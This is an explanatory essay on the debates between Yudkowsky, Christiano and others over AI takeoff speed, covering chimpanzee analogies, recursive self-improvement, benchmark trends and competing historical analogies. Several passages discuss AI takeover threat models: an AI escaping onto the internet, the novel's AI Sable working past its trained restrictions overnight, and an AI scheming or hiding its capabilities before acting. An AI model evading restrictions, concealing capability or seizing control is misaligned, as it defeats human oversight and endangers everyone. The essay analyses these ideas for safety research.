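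Alexander illustrates what this could mean for AI with an exercise he calls very unlikely and forced. If intelligence began evolving 500 million years ago, the roughly seven million years since humans and chimpanzees last shared an ancestor are 1.4% of that time. On the same scale, AI would go from chimpanzee-level to human-level in a little under one year, which is 1.4% of the 67 years between the start of AI research in about 1955 and Alexander's review. A chimpanzee-level AI probably couldn't double world output, so AI would go from economically minor to human-level too quickly to pass Christiano's test.

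The answer depends heavily on the starting point. Starting from the first primates, roughly 60 million years ago, the same calculation gives almost eight years, which leaves room for a four-year doubling. There is also no reason to expect AI research and evolution to spend the same share of their histories on each stage. The exercise illustrates what a short transition would look like but is almost no evidence that one will happen.

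Christiano admits that the human case looks awkward for him. He answers that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction, and the abilities that make humans powerful, such as doing science and using technology, helped with that only a little. Evolution could therefore have left a large overhang of simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at inventing things without helping them have more offspring. Once such changes did help them reproduce, evolution made them quickly. AI developers, by contrast, are trying to make useful systems from the start. If an easy change would make a product ten times more useful, somebody will make it early, so no large reserve of easy improvements can build up.

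Alexander compares the chimpanzee to a company that designs brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. When it finally hires salespeople, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. Only a company strangely uninterested in profit could leave such an opportunity unused for so long.

Yudkowsky partly accepts this. He says that neither chimpanzees nor humans evolved to be generally useful, and that progress should look at least somewhat different when people deliberately train AI to be general. GPT-3 and MuZero already covered surprisingly wide ranges of tasks while being shallower than a chimpanzee. But he doesn't see why that would guarantee a stage at which AI has 95% of human depth in 80% of subjects and a tenth of the effect on the world. He argues that showing evolution worked under different conditions removes a reason to expect a leap in AI but doesn't give a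 reason to expect a smooth path.

Christiano persuaded Alexander that the chimpanzee example shouldn't carry much weight. That seems right if the question is how likely a leap is. But the example is still evidence that a leap is possible, because the broad design exists whatever evolution was selecting for. Christiano's reply does give a reason why developers might reach that design through useful intermediate systems.

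That reason depends on developers finding the opportunities. In a follow-up written the next day, Yudkowsky said that Christiano's view leaves no room for secrets about how to build AGI. If only one group recognises the right approach, it could spend a billion dollars on it before anyone has spent a hundred million, and many easy improvements would still be available. He thought technology often advances in such neglected places. Christiano expected investment to become so large and the right direction so widely known that this would be very hard. He said he would move toward Yudkowsky's view if total spending on AI research leapt from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year, or if people were unable or unwilling to use AI to speed up AI research and then suddenly started to. Strict regulation could therefore also create an overhang, even if the technology had been improving smoothly.

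### Was the difference brain size or design?

On 21 September 2021, Cotra narrowed the chimpanzee argument by asking Yudkowsky what would change if the transition from chimpanzees to humans had come mostly from bigger brains. He said that would be a very different world and would affect his view of takeoff. If adding more of the same brings steady, predictable returns, intelligence is less strange and less dangerous than he thinks.

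He doubted it because elephants have brains three to four times as heavy as human brains. A given increase in brain size also takes a smaller share of a large animal's energy. If size were enough, he argued, elephants or large dinosaurs should have become intelligent long before humans did. He inferred that human ancestors had better mental algorithms, which made each extra neuron more valuable.

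Christiano answered that elephants need large brains partly to run large bodies, and that birds do clever things with very small ones, so evolution plainly does not build every possible brain. He thought primates and birds had both found good algorithms much earlier and then grew bigger brains at an accelerating rate. He argued that chimpanzees are already exceptionally intelligent animals, and that it would be a strange coincidence if the key to human intelligence had appeared only after the human and chimpanzee lineages separated. Judging by how intelligence varies with brain size among people, he also estimated that shrinking a human brain to a chimpanzee's size would lower intelligence by about four standard deviations, to an IQ of 40, which he thought was roughly the right range for a chimpanzee. Yudkowsky replied that people with an IQ of 40 mostly have damaged brains rather than small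 healthy ones, so the comparison may not be fair.

Yudkowsky and Christiano turned out to have been defending claims about different periods. Yudkowsky was most confident that human ancestors had better algorithms than dinosaurs, which Christiano could accept. Yudkowsky also expected many changes to the brain's design after humans and chimpanzees separated, but he held this less firmly and did not insist on one decisive innovation. Cotra suggested that in Christiano's view the big innovations come early, while the systems that use them are still weak, and that a long period of enlarging and adjusting those systems follows. Christiano said this was roughly right. The crux is therefore better stated as how capable an AI will be when its developers find the last major idea, rather than as "chimpanzees against humans".

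### Recursive self-improvement and criticality

The other fundamental disagreement is about AI that improves AI. Alexander thinks this is where Yudkowsky most wants to take the discussion. Yudkowsky argues that economic trends describe what human minds achieve at human speed, so they may stop applying when the minds change. He had once objected on these grounds to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected computer chips to keep improving at their usual pace even after machines became superintelligent. If human engineers need 18 months to double the density of transistors on a chip, minds running a million times as fast could do the same amount of thinking in about 47 seconds. Other constraints, such as the time needed to build factories, would then matter far more.

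Christiano accepts that AI research done by AI will lead to runaway growth. But he argues that this growth need not begin suddenly, because AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI that is great at it. He expects AI to speed up research slightly at first, then significantly, then enormously.

Yudkowsky replied with a comparison to a nuclear reactor. When an atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split other atoms. The multiplication factor is the average number of further splits that each one causes. If the factor is k, a reaction of size 1 has size kⁿ after n generations. Changing k from 0.999 to 1.001 is a tiny adjustment, but the results differ enormously:

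| Generations | Factor 0.999 | Factor 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 22,000 |

After 10,000 generations, one reaction has almost stopped and the other is more than 400 million times as large. Yudkowsky thinks this refutes the idea that a smooth change in a system must produce a smooth change in its effects.

The calculation refutes that idea as a general rule, but the table also shows that the two reactions are almost identical after ten generations. A reactor can go through 10,000 generations very quickly because each takes a small fraction of a second. If an AI needed a month to produce its successor, 10,000 generations would take more than 800 years. The analogy supports a sudden takeoff only if the cycle of improvement is very short or the factor rises well above one soon after passing it.

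Alexander makes a different objection, that AI research has no obvious equivalent of a reactor's loss of neutrons. An AI that discovers a better algorithm still has it the next day, so any AI that can consistently improve itself is already "critical" in some sense. He imagines Elon Musk replacing his brain with an equally capable computer that he can modify, then living forever and studying AI. Musk might need a year for a breakthrough that raises his IQ by one point. The next might take longer, because he has already found the easiest improvement, or less time, because he is now slightly cleverer. He would probably reach any given level of intelligence eventually, and the interesting question is how long it would take.

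Alexander is right that intelligence wouldn't decay, but the analogy works better if k describes the size of each new gain. Suppose a first improvement adds one unit of ability, and each improvement makes possible another that is k times as large. The gains eventually add up to 2 units if k is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9, and 100 if it is 0.99. If k is 1 or more, they grow without limit. Ability never decays in this version, but it still levels off if k is below 1. Christiano considers the same possibility in his essay when he mentions systems that "fizzle out" after a few improvements.

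This version also supports Christiano's view, because systems with k just below 1 already achieve a lot. If developers raise k gradually from 0.5 to 0.9 and then to 0.99, they will see self-improvement become five times and then fifty times as productive as it was at 0.5, before it runs away. Whether they have time to react depends on how quickly k rises, which can't be determined from the reactor analogy or the algebra.

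Yudkowsky estimates that AI will take a month, or possibly an hour, to go from mediocre at self-improvement to great at it. He bases this on humans, who went from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI in about 10,000 years, which is almost no time in evolutionary terms. On the scale that Alexander used for chimpanzees, 10,000 years would become about half a day. These figures have the same weakness as Alexander's one year, because they assume that AI research will divide its time the way evolution did.

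According to Alexander, Yudkowsky expects a fast process because of three further assumptions. The first is that people can run an AI on more hardware as soon as they have built it, so they need not wait years for it to make its first breakthrough. The second is that a large advantage in intelligence brings enormous advantages in research. Alexander suggests that if everyone who had ever done mathematics had an IQ of 100, Terence Tao, one of the best living mathematicians, could advance the subject by centuries in a very short time. The third is that a researcher can make many discoveries without becoming cleverer, as humans have done throughout the history of AI. Alexander finds these reasons more convincing than the comparison with a reactor, but he also cites research suggesting that science has needed an exponentially growing number of researchers to keep discoveries coming at a constant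 rate. If improving AI gets harder in the same way, cleverer researchers may only offset the growing difficulty.

Cotra reduced the dispute to how long an AI would need to turn itself into a superintelligence without human help. A system like GPT-3 would never do it. She thought Yudkowsky expected the first AI able to do it to need quite a short time, while Christiano expected it to need a very long time, with the time then falling steadily as the technology improved. Christiano called this probably the main disagreement. An AI that needed two years would matter little if human researchers could get there faster, so in his account AI takes over the research only once it is as fast as they are.

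Yudkowsky and Christiano were closer on the length of the final stage than their labels suggest. Cotra recalled Yudkowsky saying that the gap between subhuman and superhuman AI could be two hours in the middle of an intelligence explosion but could also be a couple of years, which she said is basically what Christiano believes. In the fastest version of his own model that Christiano considered plausible, AI keeps doubling its output once a year until it takes over the research, and the following doublings take six months, three months and so on. Those intervals add up to one year, so even this smooth curve would run into physical limits within a year of AI taking over. Cotra thought that much of the disagreement was about how much earlier systems would change the world before the final stage.

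### Partial help with research

Alexander's strongest argument for the gradual side is that AI can help with research long before it can do all of it. When he wrote, programmers had begun to use Codex, OpenAI's code-writing system. He treats research as the joint product of human and AI work. As AI improves, each breakthrough needs less human work, eventually only a thousandth of an hour and then none. Removing that last bit of human work should make little difference.

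Alexander considers two possible replies from Yudkowsky. One is that no AI could do two thirds of groundbreaking research, because that much would already require general intelligence. Alexander doubts this, since interns in some laboratories probably do most of the work but still need a brilliant professor to solve certain problems. The other reply is that AI will pass through the intermediate stages in hours or days. Alexander points out that Codex had probably already made AI research a little easier, yet nobody was a few days away from superintelligence. Yudkowsky would therefore have to believe that AI systems help a little, that improving them then adds nothing for a long while, and that superintelligence follows. Alexander thinks such a specific prediction needs specific evidence, and he doesn't see any.

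The intern example doesn't quite prove his point. It shows that research divides into easier and harder parts, but interns have general human intelligence and may be able to do two thirds of the work only because of it. Codex is better evidence because it was useful without a humanlike mind.

If AI does part of the research instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, research goes three times as fast when AI does two thirds of it, ten times as fast at 90%, and a hundred times as fast at 99%. Christiano can say that the world would notice a tenfold acceleration well before people stopped contributing. But people limit the speed as long as they do any fixed share of the work, and that limit disappears when their share reaches zero. The final step therefore matters little only if the AI's own work also takes time, or if another bottleneck, such as slow experiments, takes over. The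 argument also shows that intermediate stages exist, but not how long they last. Going from two thirds of the research to all of it would resemble the future Christiano expects if it took ten years, but the one Yudkowsky expects if it took three months.

### Does the danger depend on a leap?

Neither man thought AI capability had to jump for AI to be dangerous. Yudkowsky said in his comments on Christiano's essay that he could imagine fairly crude AI doubling world output over four years, and that everyone would still die afterwards. Christiano said on 21 September that his reasons for worrying about alignment were almost unrelated to the speed of takeoff, although a fast takeoff would make early preparation more valuable. He worried because it is easy to create powerful competitors with different goals. By their own accounts, they could have settled the argument about takeoff and still disagreed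 about the chance of catastrophe.

Critics raised the question again after Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. Clara Collier, reviewing the book for Asterisk that September, wrote that its claim that extinction is nearly inevitable relies centrally on fast takeoff, and that Yudkowsky and Soares barely argue for fast takeoff. They say humanity gets only one attempt at aligning a superintelligence. Collier thinks this assumes that present systems are too different from a superintelligence to teach researchers anything useful. If progress is continuous, even if fairly fast, she expects people to have more than one attempt. She also notes that Yudkowsky once predicted AI would pass almost immediately from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein, but it has spent a good while between the two.

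Max Harms, a novelist and technical alignment researcher, replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He agrees that Yudkowsky considers an intelligence explosion at least somewhat likely, and he shares that view. But he argues that the main steps of the book's case, including those about unintended goals and power-seeking, don't depend on one. He adds that the book's takeover story deliberately features an AI that can't improve itself much until people have lost control.

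Harms compares superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers have discovered too late for more than one mission to deflect it. Engineers' existing knowledge of spacecraft is relevant, but if the mission failed, everyone would die and nobody could try again. Similarly, he says, an AI that tries to take over the world and fails may teach people something, but it doesn't give them experience with an AI strong enough to succeed. He accepts that a long period with weaker systems would probably improve researchers' skill by giving them practice on easier goals, but he thinks they would still have only one attempt at the hard one.

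In the comments, Collier withdrew her claim that the book depends on an intelligence explosion in the strict sense, but maintained that it needs some radical discontinuity between the first dangerous system and earlier ones. In the book's story, the developers of an AI called Sable leave it to think for sixteen hours overnight, and it works out how to get past the restrictions they trained into it. Collier read this as an AI suddenly acquiring new abilities that all the earlier safety work fails to contain. A defender of the book pointed out that earlier systems in the story have similar thoughts and that Sable differs from them by three technical advances, about as many as separate some real model generations.

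Collier also questioned whether there is a single level of intelligence at which an AI can take over the world. Developing biological weapons, for example, might require many slow experiments however clever the designer is. She expects a wide range of systems that surpass human experts but can't defeat everyone, and she thinks what happens in that range depends on how people and other AIs respond.

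Harms is right that people get no second chance after a successful takeover, even if progress is gradual and the AI that takes over is only slightly stronger than the one before it. But how well people prepare for the decisive attempt matters more than how many attempts they get, and continuity supports Collier's case here. If methods that worked on one generation of AI usually work on the next with some repairs, researchers will face the dangerous generation with tested methods. Harms himself says it is hard to tell whether the first dangerous AI will closely resemble its predecessors. It might be the first for which scheming is worth the effort, since a weaker AI would gain nothing by it. Behaviour would then change abruptly even though ability had risen smoothly, as Yudkowsky described to Christiano when he discussed concealment.

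Buck Shlegeris, who used to work with Yudkowsky and Soares, shows in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* where a jump in capability could enter the argument. The first premise is that everyone would die if anyone built a superintelligence with current techniques in a world like today's. The second is that the world will still be like today's when someone does build it. The second premise could be true because superintelligence arrives very soon, or because weaker AI has almost no effect on the world before then. Christiano's view of takeoff directly contradicts the latter reason. Shlegeris says he made this argument himself until he began to change his mind about takeoff speeds. He once thought Yudkowsky and Soares were making it too, but no longer thinks it is the argument they intend.

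Harms conceded in the comments that the book does not prove a superintelligence would certainly kill everyone, and Collier said she would agree that the risk is unacceptably high. So whether capability will leap suddenly is not a crux between them on whether AI is extremely dangerous. It matters much more for how confident anyone can be that every method will fail, because that confidence depends on what researchers will have learned from weaker systems before they build the first one that could defeat humanity.

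## Was the disagreement about what counts as evidence?

Several readers thought the participants disagreed most deeply about what counts as evidence about stronger AI systems, which partly determines what researchers can learn from weaker ones. Ngo and Christiano wanted to judge ideas about future AI by what those ideas had already predicted. Yudkowsky trusted a simple theory that fits existing observations, and he doubted that trend lines would show when the important changes were coming. Soares noticed the difference while moderating the second Ngo log. He thought it might be a "decently sized meta-crux" that led Yudkowsky, but not Ngo, to concentrate his probabilities on one outcome.

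### What Yudkowsky missed in 2008

Ngo and Yudkowsky began that log with recursive self-improvement, which had been Yudkowsky's strongest argument against Hanson in 2008. Ngo thought Yudkowsky had relied too much on a powerful abstraction and given too little weight to how messy such abstractions become in the real world. AI had since advanced quickly without improving itself, because researchers got results by applying thousands of specialised chips to a problem. Ngo suspected that Yudkowsky was now making a similar mistake about consequentialism. He agreed that a highly consequentialist AI would be very dangerous, but thought other factors might shape the years before one exists.

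Yudkowsky accepted that he had missed something but described the mistake differently. He compared it to the mistake of company founders who worry about serving a million users, and may be right about how to do that, but fail because they can't hire enough programmers to build the app. Likewise, he said, his claims about self-improvement could be correct even though something more mundane happened first. He still expects an AI that is smart enough and has escaped human control to improve itself very fast.

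Ngo replied that the old argument had depended on the unstated premise that nothing else would make self-improvement less relevant. Yudkowsky agreed and said he had learned to state such premises explicitly. Ngo then pointed out that the argument from consequentialism to extinction depends on the same kind of premise. Anyone who learned in 2008 that a revolution in AI was coming should have become less confident that self-improvement was the key to the subject, even without knowing what the revolution would be.

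Yudkowsky thought another revolution before AGI was entirely possible, but he considered it a mistake to count on one that brings a particular benefit, like hoping to win the lottery because the first ball matches. He put the chance that such a "miracle" saves the world below 10%, largely because people seem unprepared to take advantage of one. He is right that an unspecified surprise is no reason to expect good news. But the possibility of one spreads probability over more outcomes, which weakens a confident forecast of disaster more than it weakens Ngo's uncertain one.

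### What a deep theory should predict

Yudkowsky's idea of consequentialism is based on the theory of *expected utility*, which describes an agent that assigns each outcome a value, multiplies the value by the outcome's probability, and chooses the action with the highest total. Suppose someone has time to apply for only one of two jobs. She values the first at 100 and has a 30% chance of getting it, and she values the second at 50 with an 80% chance. The first application is worth 30 and the second 40, so she applies for the second job.

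Ngo asked which successful predictions people had made with this theory, perhaps in economics. Yudkowsky answered that the Apollo programme was much deeper evidence, since brains that evolved on the savannah had taken people to the moon. Ngo said he was asking for predictions, not for evidence in favour of the abstraction in general.

According to Yudkowsky, such a simple theory rarely produces new predictions because people usually already know what it implies from common sense. Evolutionary psychology implies that people will enjoy sex, which impresses nobody because everyone already knew it, but the theory also explains why people didn't evolve to love rolling down hills instead. Expected utility similarly implies that people want some things more than others, and that someone who wants money will look for a way around a regulation that stops them making it. He said his fears about AI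 came from nothing more exotic than implications like these.

Ngo agreed that fitting known facts counts in a theory's favour. But he worried that people easily overestimate how much those facts support an elegant theory, and he considered falsifiable predictions almost the only reliable protection against this error. He noted that evolutionary theory has made new predictions as well as explaining known facts, and he expected any deep theory to do the same.

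Yudkowsky asked what new prediction probability theory had ever made. Ngo cited most applications of the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent quantities tends to follow a bell curve. Yudkowsky replied that by this standard he could claim every algorithm that uses expected utility as evidence for expected utility theory, which he thought was too easy a way to win the point. Ngo thought such algorithms were better than nothing but tested only shallow properties of the theory.

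Yudkowsky and Ngo also drew opposite conclusions from the lack of data. Yudkowsky said people have only two major examples of general problem-solving, natural selection and human beings. They can reason carefully about those two, or they can profess humility and then rely on some other theory without admitting it. Ngo thought that with only two examples, it mattered more that nobody had used the theory Yudkowsky relied on to predict anything new about them. Yudkowsky compared himself to a man lost in a forest who tries to work out which way is north rather than keep lamenting that he has no map. He added that the man should be less confident than he would be with one. Ngo answered that he thought people were less lost than Yudkowsky did, so it mattered if the theory implying they were lost had weaknesses.

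Ngo's and Yudkowsky's positions were closer than their tone suggests. Ngo gave some credit to a theory that fits old data, and Yudkowsky agreed that a theory that only fits old data deserves less confidence. They disagreed about how much less, which matters a great deal when someone uses the theory to conclude that catastrophe is nearly certain.

Yudkowsky also accused Ngo of applying his standard selectively. At the end of the session, he asked whether Ngo had demanded detailed predictions from Christiano's "Takeoff Speeds", much of which explains why its view needn't fit the evolution of humans. The question was reasonable, because although the essay makes a prediction about economic growth, nobody can check it until AI is already transforming the economy.

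### A prediction about bacteria

In the comments, the LessWrong user John Wentworth offered the kind of prediction Ngo wanted. A bacterium can often turn chemical A into chemical B and also turn B into A, because sometimes its surroundings contain more A and sometimes more B. If each conversion uses one unit of energy, a cell that ran both at once would use two units and have the same chemicals as before. Wentworth predicted that bacteria suppress one of the two conversions. More generally, he predicted that a biologist could assign a value to every chemical in a cell so that the cell suppresses any reaction whose ingredients have a higher total value than its products.

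Yudkowsky hadn't seen experimental results on this. If a cell broke the rule, he would expect biologists to find a hidden benefit that explained the waste. Cells sometimes burn energy to respond quickly to changes, for example. If biologists looked and found no benefit, he would count that as a very big strike against the theory. Ngo welcomed the example and thought collecting more like it was one of the most promising ways to bridge the gap between Yudkowsky and his critics. But even a confirmed prediction would only be evidence that natural selection removes waste from cells, and wouldn't settle how much planning an AI needs to do useful science.

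Another reader argued that a good theory can be beyond this kind of test. Conservation of energy, for example, follows from a symmetry in the laws of physics, so a person who understands the connection can't coherently imagine our universe without it. In this reader's view, a critic of such a theory has to find an error in the derivation or its premises, and asking how many predictions it has made is a shortcut.

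Ngo replied that expected utility isn't in that position. He thought it was well defined in very limited artificial settings but might be only an evocative metaphor outside them. He compared being asked how it was wrong about AI to being asked how fluid dynamics is wrong about the economy, given that money flows. He also distinguished what Yudkowsky should believe from what other people should. In his view, a person with strong intuitions may be right to trust them, but observers without time to absorb those intuitions need some other evidence that they are accurate.

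In the same comments, Ngo said he couldn't tell why Yudkowsky found consequentialism so much more compelling than he did. Yudkowsky might understand its details and implications better, or the two might have different intuitions about how far to trust any high-level abstraction. Only the second possibility would make method the crux, since explaining the theory better could resolve the first.

### Smooth scores and sudden abilities

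Readers of the first takeoff debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano had a similar argument about language models. The comment thread *To me GPT-3 feels much (much) closer to my mainline than to Eliezer’s* (2021) began with a graph from Matthew Barnett, who writes questions for the forecasting site Metaculus. The graph plotted the perplexity of successive models on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text.

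Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower scores are better. The model assigns a probability to every word that could come next. If the words that actually appear had probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n). For three words with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64 and the perplexity is 4, which means the model is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely words. The LessWrong discussion *Where is human level on text prediction gpts task* gives GPT-2 a score of 35.8 on Penn Treebank. On another collection of text, where GPT-2 scored 42.2, it gives a human score of about 12.

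Barnett's graph showed GPT-3 slightly ahead of the earlier trend. He estimated that ordinary progress would have reached the same score within one or two years. He suggested that GPT-3 had seemed impressive mainly because OpenAI was good at marketing it. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied that the marketing had consisted of releasing a paper, and that many of the paper's first readers had found it disappointing. Barnett withdrew the word "marketing" but maintained that the result had been fairly predictable.

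Gwern's first objection was that a trend doesn't continue by itself. Progress comes from a series of methods, each of which improves slowly, then quickly, then hardly at all. The overall trend line stays straight only if somebody finds the next method in time. GPT-3 mattered because it showed that enlarging language models still worked when many people had expected it to stop working. Alexander agrees in Astral Codex Ten that this is important but doesn't think it counts against Christiano's claim that progress is gradual and predictable.

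The second objection was that nobody had known what the scores meant. Gwern used a related measure, bits per character, which is the average number of bits needed to encode each character using the model's predictions. He said that no one can tell from the scores why a model at 0.80 is useful, while one at 0.90 is largely useless and one at 0.95 is a toy. If a word and the space after it take up six characters, those scores correspond to perplexities of about 28, 42 and 52. In a conversation Gwern imagined, a forecaster offers to extrapolate the trend in scores but can't tell him at what score a model could hack computers and escape onto the internet, or which ability will appear next.

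To explain the point, Alexander imagines a model whose perplexity starts at 100 and falls by one point a year. After 20 years it scores 80 and is useless, but a year later it scores 79 and can take over the world. Its perplexity fell steadily, but the changes people cared about came suddenly. In his second example, an AI's effective IQ triples every year. Somebody publishes a minor paper when it rises from 5 to 15, but society changes completely when it rises from 66 to 200.

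Yudkowsky agreed with Gwern and said this was part of why he found it hard to bet with Christiano. He compared the gradualists' argument to a shell game. After a jump in the abilities people care about, gradualists point to a different measure that was smooth all along, then tell everyone to expect smooth progress in the abilities. He thought the world could end while many underlying trends stayed smooth, and that a forecaster could use those trends to predict the important jumps only after watching AI develop on several other planets.

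Christiano replied that he wasn't relying on perplexity. He would gladly make gradualist predictions about the jobs AI does, how much people pay for it, or its performance on any existing benchmark. If Yudkowsky thought none of these captured what mattered, he could propose another measure, and if he couldn't, Christiano would be sceptical. Yudkowsky answered that people want to know when humans will land on the moon, not whether their brains have grown along a smooth curve for a million years. Milestones like that are hard to define even afterwards. He asked Christiano to name milestones and headlines for the next five years, and admitted he hadn't asked during their debate because it seemed unfair.

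Other commenters tried to work out when a smooth measure is useful. One cited a Google paper that found a nearly straight-line relationship between a chatbot's perplexity and human ratings of how sensible and specific its replies were. Another used Elo ratings, where a formula converts the gap between two players' ratings into an expected result. Suppose a Go program starts 400 points below the human champion and gains 200 a year. It should win about 9% of their games at first, 50% after two years and 91% after four. Anyone with the rating graph and the formula could predict this fast change, but nobody has a formula for predicting from perplexity whether a model can escape onto the internet.

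Yudkowsky accepts this kind of forecast. In a later discussion with Christiano and Cotra, he said that people can sometimes predict a surprising event from a steady trend if they know which threshold matters and it isn't far away. The disagreement is therefore about whether anyone will know the thresholds in time.

Some abilities may also appear between one model and the next, and one commenter gave arithmetic as an example. If someone could train models of every size, their arithmetic scores might rise smoothly along an S-shaped curve. But developers make each model much larger than the last, so scores can move halfway up the curve in one step, as happened with GPT-3. The commenter feared a similar step toward the ability to end the world, without warning.

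Barnett conceded that he knew of no one who had predicted in 2018 which abilities would appear at which model size, though he added that people rarely make such specific predictions about anything. Another commenter defended trends by comparing them with the steady fall in the cost of transistors, from which people could infer that computing had many more surprises to come, but not when the iPhone would arrive. On this view, a falling perplexity score is good evidence that the next model will be impressive but poor evidence about what it will be able to do.

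Christiano's offer is a strong answer to the shell-game charge because he lets Yudkowsky choose the measure. It works best for tasks at which AI has a history of partial success. Alexander suggests a possible measure closer to Yudkowsky's concerns, the destructiveness of the worst weapon an AI has invented, and mentions an AI that had recently rediscovered the nerve gas VX after six hours of computation. There may be no history of partial success at defeating everyone at once, particularly if an AI has reason to hide how close it is.

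### Competing analogies

Alexander thinks both men also fell into what he calls "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps offering comparisons that support its own forecast. In his example, one side says AI will advance slowly because it is an economic change like the Industrial Revolution, and the other says it will advance quickly because it is a weapon like the nuclear bomb. He extends the exchange to the absurd argument that AI will advance slowly because its metal case makes it like a turtle.

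Alexander lists nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers, AlphaGo, AlphaFold and Bitcoin among Yudkowsky's favourite examples. Yudkowsky argues that no cryptocurrency before Bitcoin used 95% of the same ideas and carried 10% as many transactions. Christiano prefers the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, ships, computers, and chess engines, which improved along a steady curve. Alexander notes that Yudkowsky himself concluded in 2013 that the possible analogies contradict each other, and that people should reason about how AI works instead.

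Christiano and colleagues show how the same event can support both sides. In 1903 the Wright brothers flew at Kitty Hawk, where earlier machines like theirs had failed to fly elsewhere. Yudkowsky compares the arrival of AGI to that flight, which simply happened and which people at the time couldn't have predicted from the history of travel. Cotra explained that Christiano compares the flight to something like AlexNet, a neural network that greatly improved image recognition in 2012. The first flight had little effect on travel, and aircraft became important only after decades of investment. By this comparison, AI has already had its equivalent of the first flight and is now in the long period of improvement. More facts about aviation won't determine which comparison is right.

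Yudkowsky said he discussed such examples only because other people found them relevant, and that he didn't think nuclear weapons or the lengths of bridges had anything to do with AI. The bridge example came from an AI Impacts study of sudden jumps in the history of technology. Cotra defended the study as a way to estimate how often one clever idea brings a far larger improvement than usual when people are putting a lot of resources into improving something. She argued that this doesn't assume AI resembles a bridge. Shulman argued that such leaps are rare when thousands or millions of people contribute, including in computer science. AI could still accelerate wildly by speeding up its own development, but an unprecedented leap in algorithms at the same moment would require what he called a "separate, additional miracle".

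Bensinger objected that the existence of an efficient algorithm for human-level scientific reasoning is a fact about computer science, and he didn't see how the history of ships or bridges could reveal it. This is true of whether the algorithm exists, but the history of other inventions is some evidence about how soon people will find it and whether they will find worse versions first, since those also depend on how people search.

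Alexander's charge therefore applies better to comparing AI with single famous inventions than to using base rates. But Christiano's examples also have a weakness. When Yudkowsky brought up sudden advances like AlphaGo, Christiano answered that too few people had been working on the problem to fill in the gaps. That may be correct, but unless he says beforehand how much effort is enough, he can discount a jump after the fact.

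### Shah's two lists

In issue 171 of his newsletter, Shah wrote that Christiano and Yudkowsky seemed to be "mostly talking past each other", so he listed the ideas behind each view separately and left out their replies to one another.

His list of reasons to expect sudden progress includes the chimpanzee and nuclear arguments, regulation, and an AI that waits until it can hide everything. It also includes the ideas that a machine with 19 of its 20 necessary parts may do nothing until it gets the last one, and that a new approach may begin with unimpressive prototypes but improve much faster than the old one once it starts to work.

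On the gradual side, Shah writes that a measure tends to rise smoothly when many people are working hard to raise it. A forecaster can estimate from past data how much each unit of effort achieves, then combine that with the current level of effort. In the edition recorded for the Alignment Newsletter Podcast, he ranks semiconductors first by current effort, followed by machine translation and then coding assistants. Semiconductors should therefore improve most smoothly and coding assistants least smoothly. This gives readers a way to test Christiano's explanation of AlphaGo, by checking whether progress becomes smoother as investment grows.

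Shah found the two lists compatible. He believed every item to some degree and wasn't sure that Christiano or Yudkowsky would strongly reject any of them, so he concluded that they must disagree about claims neither had yet stated. The items are easy to combine. For example, a company can smoothly improve each of a product's 20 parts but have nothing to sell until the last one works, and may then smoothly improve the finished product for years.

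The exchange about Kitty Hawk supports Shah's complaint that the two sides talked past each other, but his lists may make their views look more compatible than they are. The lists leave out recursive self-improvement, so someone could accept all nine items and still disagree with Yudkowsky about what happens once AI takes over AI research.

### Why the cruxes were hard to find

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, written for a competition at Berkeley, gives the fullest outside account of the group conversation about technology forecasting. Its author blames the unfiltered format for some of the confusion, but also thinks the participants disagreed about what each example showed, whether it was relevant to AI, and which questions to ask.

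According to the post, AI Impacts researchers examined 38 trends and found ten large, well-supported jumps, each equal to at least a century of progress at the earlier rate. They had looked for trends that might contain jumps, so ten out of 38 isn't a fair estimate of how common jumps are. A LessWrong commenter who tried to estimate the frequency directly got 24%. Shah thought the figure for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5%, before allowing for the chance that this way of reasoning is wrong.

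Shah and Bensinger also discussed what could justify departing from such a figure. Bensinger argued that physicists could have estimated the power of a nuclear bomb by calculation and would have learned nothing from the history of steam engines. Shah replied that the bomb relied on entirely new physics, which was a reason to expect a jump even before anyone had done the calculation. He saw no equivalent in AI, though there might be one if general intelligence were a different kind of thing from what neural networks do. He said this felt close to a crux for him, which brought the disagreement about how to use historical evidence back to the question of what intelligence is.

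The same thing happened when Yudkowsky applied gradualism to people. As Yudkowsky told it, Steve Jobs looked for a successor at Apple who shared his taste in design and couldn't find one, even though he could offer almost any salary. Yudkowsky thought a gradualist should have expected a world of eight billion people to contain many who were nearly as good as Jobs. Christiano answered that he didn't draw conclusions about AI from differences between people. Both then suspected that their real disagreement was about the nature of intelligence, and they didn't get much further.

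Soares observed at the end of that conversation that the participants struggled to use each other's models. Yudkowsky and Bensinger couldn't apply the gradual model without making bad predictions about Steve Jobs. Christiano and Karnofsky couldn't apply the idea that valuable secrets are waiting to be found without making bad predictions about start-ups that develop new materials. The forum post's author compares this with an older essay in which Yudkowsky lists reasons why reasonable people keep disagreeing. They may rely on intuitions that are hard to put into words, or on patterns they have learned to recognise from experience.

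Yudkowsky's own explanation to Christiano and colleagues was that he and Christiano each believe their view follows from looking at the present-day world, so each asks the other for a bold prediction about the near future and is disappointed. Yudkowsky saw no record of people using Christiano's style of thinking to foresee surprising technologies, and joked about putting his $6,000 retirement account into whatever Christiano and Shulman recommended, to see whether it worked. He was asking Christiano for the same kind of track record Ngo had asked him for earlier that month.

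Cotra pointed out that Christiano had offered to bet on any quantity Yudkowsky chose. Yudkowsky worried that if he named a trend he believed in, Christiano would adopt it as his own forecast. Yudkowsky also expected most benchmark trends to continue for now, partly because developers work to raise those scores. Several more years of steady benchmark results would therefore do little to show which of them was right.

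## What predictions did the disagreement produce, and how have they turned out?

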